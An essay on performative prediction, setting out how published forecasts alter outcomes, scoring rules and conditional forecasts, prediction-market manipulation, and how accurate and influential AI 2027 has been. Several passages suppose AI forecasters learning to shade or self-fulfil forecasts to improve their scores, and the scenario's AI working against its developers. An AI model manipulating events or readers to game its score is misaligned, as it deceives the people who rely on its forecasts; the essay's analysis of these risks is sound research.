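If a government acts whenever a published forecast passes a fixed threshold, every number the forecaster could publish can be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that criminals will use a new model in a major cyberattack this year if it is left unrestricted, and a 20% chance if it is restricted. Officials will restrict the model if the published forecast is above 50%. If the forecaster publishes 80%, officials restrict the model and the true probability is 20%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, officials do nothing and the true probability is 80%. The least inaccurate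 forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 30 percentage points.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the same kind of example for Covid-19, in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%.

Few governments react so mechanically. If the chance of restrictions rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%, there would be no jump, and a forecast of 50% would be correct. But a small departure from 50% would produce a much larger error. If a forecaster published 48%, the true probability would be 30%.

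Perdomo (2025) explains in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can also get around a jump by choosing between two numbers at random. In one example, publishing any number up to 50% makes the true probability one percentage point higher than that number, and publishing any number above 50% makes it one point lower, so no single number is right. But if the forecaster flips a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the event happens almost exactly as often as the forecasts imply.

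Perdomo proves that algorithms can find well-calibrated forecasts by trial and error, no matter how people react to them. The guarantee gets tighter as the number of cases grows, so it could help a school system that makes thousands of predictions about its pupils. Labs have made far too few decisions about pausing for anyone to learn this way how they react to forecasts.

Calibration is also a weak standard here. The coin-flipping forecaster's forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. Their Brier score is about 0.25 (lower is better), no better than always forecasting 50%. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the score would be 0.01. Publishing 100% would score equally well.

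### Why accuracy can reward manipulation

The Brier score normally rewards honesty, because an ordinary forecaster can't change the part of the expected score that depends on how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can influence the event can improve that part of their score by making the event more predictable.

Suppose a website forecasts whether the leading labs will sign an agreement to limit their models. Each lab is more willing to sign if it expects the others to, so the forecast is self-fulfilling:

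g(f) = 0.1 + 0.8f.

The only honest forecast is 50%.

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score in the table. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should announce 0% or 100%, although each is wrong by ten percentage points. Both get the same score, so this forecaster has no reason to care whether the agreement almost certainly happens or almost certainly fails.

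The temptation to publish a dishonest forecast is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose the honest forecast is 30%, and moving the forecast by ten points shifts the true probability by only two. The forecaster then scores best by publishing 23%, which makes the true probability 29%. The expected gain in score is about 0.003, which hardly seems worth the trouble for a person. An AI system trained over thousands of rounds to improve its score could still learn to shade its forecasts this way.

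Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives one outcome a probability of 100%. They simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a scale where two forecasters who were each certain of a different outcome would be 1.41 apart.

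Training on resolved questions, as Mantic and others do, doesn't directly reward this behaviour, because a model's answer can't change something that has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could still arise. A system might learn to search for whatever answer will score best, and keep doing so after people start reading its forecasts. Competition could also favour systems whose forecasts happen to be self-fulfilling, because customers would see only their excellent records. These risks are theoretical, and Hudson does not report a deployed forecasting system doing this.

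### Changing how forecasters are scored

One proposed remedy is a scoring rule designed for forecasts that affect events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in a model with yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a rule can make the best-scoring yes-or-no forecast arbitrarily close to honest if there is a known limit on how sharply the forecaster can influence events.

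Such rules have the practical drawback of penalizing errors near some probabilities far more than errors near others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee answers arbitrarily close to honest ones, and a question about which month a lab will release its next model has at least twelve.

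A forecaster may also have several honest forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and whose readers withdraw their money if they expect one. In their example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts, because each becomes accurate when the newspaper publishes it. Most people would prefer 10%, but accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it over 90%. There could also be several accurate forecasts of how many labs will cut their safety testing, if each lab tests less when it expects others to.

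Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so that a forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. This gap is hard to estimate. If one could observe two independent outcomes under the same forecast f, each recorded as 1 or 0, one could use (f − first outcome) × (f − second outcome), which on average equals the squared gap. A hospital with many similar patients could come close to observing such a pair, but a government decides only once whether to sign a particular treaty.

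### Forecasting each option separately

Conditional forecasts fix the threshold problem. In the cyberattack example, the forecaster can publish "80% if the government does not restrict the model and 20% if it does". Both numbers stay correct whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the event only through the action it conditions on. If publication also gave criminals the idea of attacking, the numbers would be wrong.

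AI systems have so far been weaker at conditional questions. These questions also give forecasters another incentive to lie when the reader uses the answers to choose a policy. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to a minister who wants labs to sign an agreement. The labs have a 50% chance of signing under policy A and a 25% chance under policy B. If the forecaster is honest, the minister chooses A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the minister chooses B, so the forecast for A is never tested, and the expected score improves to 0.19 because the result under B is easier to predict.

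The minister could prevent this by sometimes choosing a policy at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But few governments would agree to adopt a bad policy occasionally for the sake of honest forecasts.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and reward each for their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Choosing an easier event to predict then helps everyone equally, so it gives no forecaster an advantage. Suppose two forecasters both understate policy A at 20%. If one switches to the honest 50%, and the minister acts on the more hopeful forecast for each policy, the minister chooses A. The honest forecaster then beats the other by 0.09 on average, which is the square of the 0.3 difference between their forecasts.

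Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, only this kind of zero-sum scoring allows both honest answers and the best choice. In computer experiments with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, it also reduced manipulation by models that had already learned to manipulate. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but in AI policy, one forecaster might have a friend inside a lab. That forecaster would beat the others most easily on questions about that lab, and so could still gain by steering the minister towards a policy that depends on the lab.

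### Secrecy

An intelligence agency can keep its forecast of a foreign government's next move secret from that government. But the forecast is useful only if the agency shows it to its own country's leaders, and their reaction may change what the foreign government does.

Some researchers have suggested a partial version for AI, in which the system predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its builders would withhold a random share of its answers and score only those, so influencing readers would not improve the system's score. But in the early-release example, the system would report something like 80%, the chance if the lab never saw the forecast. A reader would still have to work out how the lab would react to seeing the forecast.

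Keeping a forecast secret also gives its holder an advantage. A lab with a good private forecast of export rules could buy chips before its rivals, and outsiders could not check the forecaster's record.

### Do public odds change decisions?

Most of the research on reactions to forecasts is about voters. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes the bandwagon effect, in which people move towards a candidate or policy that a poll shows to be popular. Other people move towards the party that is behind. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues link the first reaction to mental shortcuts and the second to a sense of fairness. They note that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are. If the effects are equally strong, they could cancel out, and the poll would still be correct even though it had changed many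 votes.

The form of a forecast also affects how people respond to it. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people felt more certain about who would win an election when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw the expected share of votes. In a game with small sums of money at stake, people were also less likely to pay to vote when the probability strongly favored one side.

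Executives don't necessarily react like voters, but at least one has openly acted on a prediction market about himself. In October 2025, people had bet about $84,000 on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would use on a call with investors. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out a list of the words. The subject of a market can therefore decide its result on a whim. But Armstrong gave up nothing by doing this, so it is weak evidence about whether odds could change a product launch or a safety decision.

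### Pushing the price

Having many small traders partly protects a market against the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a fixed point, because no single trade can shift the event much. A trader with enough money to move the price is in the same position as the website forecasting the labs' agreement.

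Someone might also pay to move a price in order to influence the people who read it. Suppose a lobby group wants an AI treaty to look hopeless. The fair price is 30 cents, and the group sells 50,000 contracts at an average of 20 cents until the price reaches 10. It expects to lose ten cents on each contract, or $5,000 in total, which would be a small sum for lobbying if ministers took the 10% forecast seriously.

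Early studies suggested that other traders usually defeat attempts to manipulate a prediction market. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some participants in a laboratory market to push the price up. The others allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades in a market on the 2000 American presidential election and found that prices soon returned to their earlier levels. Other traders have a reason to correct a manipulated price because they can profit by trading against it.

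More recent evidence is less reassuring for small markets. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 play-money markets on Manifold. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to move when they had more traders or when outsiders could look up another estimate. Many AI policy questions have few traders and no other estimate.

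Large markets can stay distorted for a while too. In the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential campaign, one trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet there on Mitt Romney, and lost around $4 million. Researchers could not establish whether the trader was trying to make Romney look stronger or just made a bad bet.

AI forecasting systems could spread a false price further. Many of them use market prices as evidence, so an official who checked a manipulated price against an AI forecast might think two independent sources agreed. But Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects cheap AI traders to bring competition to thousands of small markets, which would make manipulation more expensive.

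Traders can also pressure the people who report the result. Alexander mentions bettors threatening journalists to suppress information that would cost them money, though he thinks such cases are rare.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known published forecast of what AI labs and governments will do. It is a story that describes month by month how an imaginary American lab, OpenBrain, might build AI far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

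In the scenario, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. In early 2027 it keeps its latest model for internal use. China gathers its AI researchers into one national effort and steals the model. The American government becomes more and more involved with OpenBrain. In October 2027, the public learns that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its developers, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they slow down, and in the other they keep racing China and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

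Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. If the scenario helped to do that, some of its predictions would turn out wrong as a result. For example, if a government read about the predicted theft and protected the labs better, the theft would be less likely to happen.

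### How accurate has it been?

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted to take ten months would take about fifteen. In July they revised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. They judged that most non-numerical predictions were on pace.

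The figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure.

One of the lowest grades, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up work inside the labs. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader explained that this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up. They compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their old estimate for April 2025, which made progress look slower than it was. The grader also said that the labs' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

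Outsiders who checked earlier reached different conclusions. In summer 2025, the forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* argued that AI agents were falling behind, but acknowledged that they still had time to catch up. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that overall progress was only about a month behind.

AI 2027 predicted too much progress, unlike most AI forecasts from the same period, which predicted too little. Todd suggests that when the leaders of AI companies predicted a development within six months, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well.

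Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 was, in their view, the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts have continued to change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

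These grades are much better evidence about forecasting technology than about forecasting choices. The numerical ones include measures such as revenue and company valuations, and the scenario's most important decisions fall in 2027. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, about nine months before OpenBrain makes a similar decision in the story, even though the technology as a whole was behind the scenario's schedule.

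### Who read it, and did it matter?

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if the United States did.

That is evidence of attention, and perhaps of agreement with the scenario's picture of a race, but not that the scenario changed what the government did. Two months later the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, but it had been worried about China long before April 2025. The administration requested early access to powerful models more than a year after the scenario came out, after Mythos had given officials a much more immediate reason.

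AI 2027 could plausibly have made the race it describes more likely or less likely. A reader frightened by the scenario's "race" ending might support an agreement with China, while another might conclude that the United States has to win. A lab executive who believed that rivals would soon automate their research might cut safety testing to keep up. Nobody appears to have published a study that separates these effects, or that shows any lab or government changing a decision because of the scenario.

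The team behind the scenario has since moved closer to openly trying to influence policy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that a new forecast was late partly because the team had been finishing *AI 2040: Plan A* and a proposal for regulating AI in the United States. Forecasters can properly suggest how to avoid a danger they predict, but readers have more reason to check a forecast when the people who made it also want it to lead to a particular law.

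### Should everyone have an AI forecaster?

Alexander calls widely available AI forecasters "a straight win". They are cheap enough that a voter could ask one what a candidate's policies would do to the economy, and a charity could ask whether its campaign was likely to succeed. Alexander also argues that forecasting gives AI companies a fair way to let their systems express opinions on disputed subjects, because anyone can check the systems' record on other questions.

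He is less hopeful that people will listen. He observes that most people can already ask an AI to check a political claim, and many repeat false claims anyway. Still, he hopes years of good forecasts might slowly rebuild trust in expert judgment.

Harford is more wary because people often make predictions to shape the future, and some of the world's most powerful companies would control these systems. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Google DeepMind and xAI both build forecasting systems, and people will ask those systems about Google's and xAI's own products and the laws that would restrict them.

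Harford also thinks people would lose something by letting a machine do the forecasting, because officials who plan together for several possible futures may learn more from the discussion than from the final probability. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

Alexander expects competition to keep systems from being biased. If one company's system skewed its forecasts, other systems could bet against it on a prediction market and take its money. That should work well against ordinary bias, but not against a self-fulfilling forecast. If donors stopped funding the campaign for a US–China AI treaty because FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance, the treaty would become less likely. If no treaty was signed, the system would earn an almost perfect score, and anyone who had bet on the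 treaty would lose.

For the same reason, a better score on ForecastBench is not evidence that a system's forecasts don't influence events. That risk is small so far because few officials or executives seem to base decisions on AI forecasts, though nobody has measured how many do. The risk would grow if millions of people consulted the same few systems, and an error shared by those systems would then affect all of those people at once.

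Researchers could measure the effect directly by having a forecasting platform collect forecasts of decisions by companies and government agencies, publish a random half, and keep the rest sealed until the decisions were made. If forecasts near 50% came true noticeably more or less often when published, publication would be the likely cause. Detecting a shift of ten percentage points would take about 400 questions in each half. The leading AI labs and their regulators are unlikely to provide that many decisions in a year, so the test would have to include other industries.
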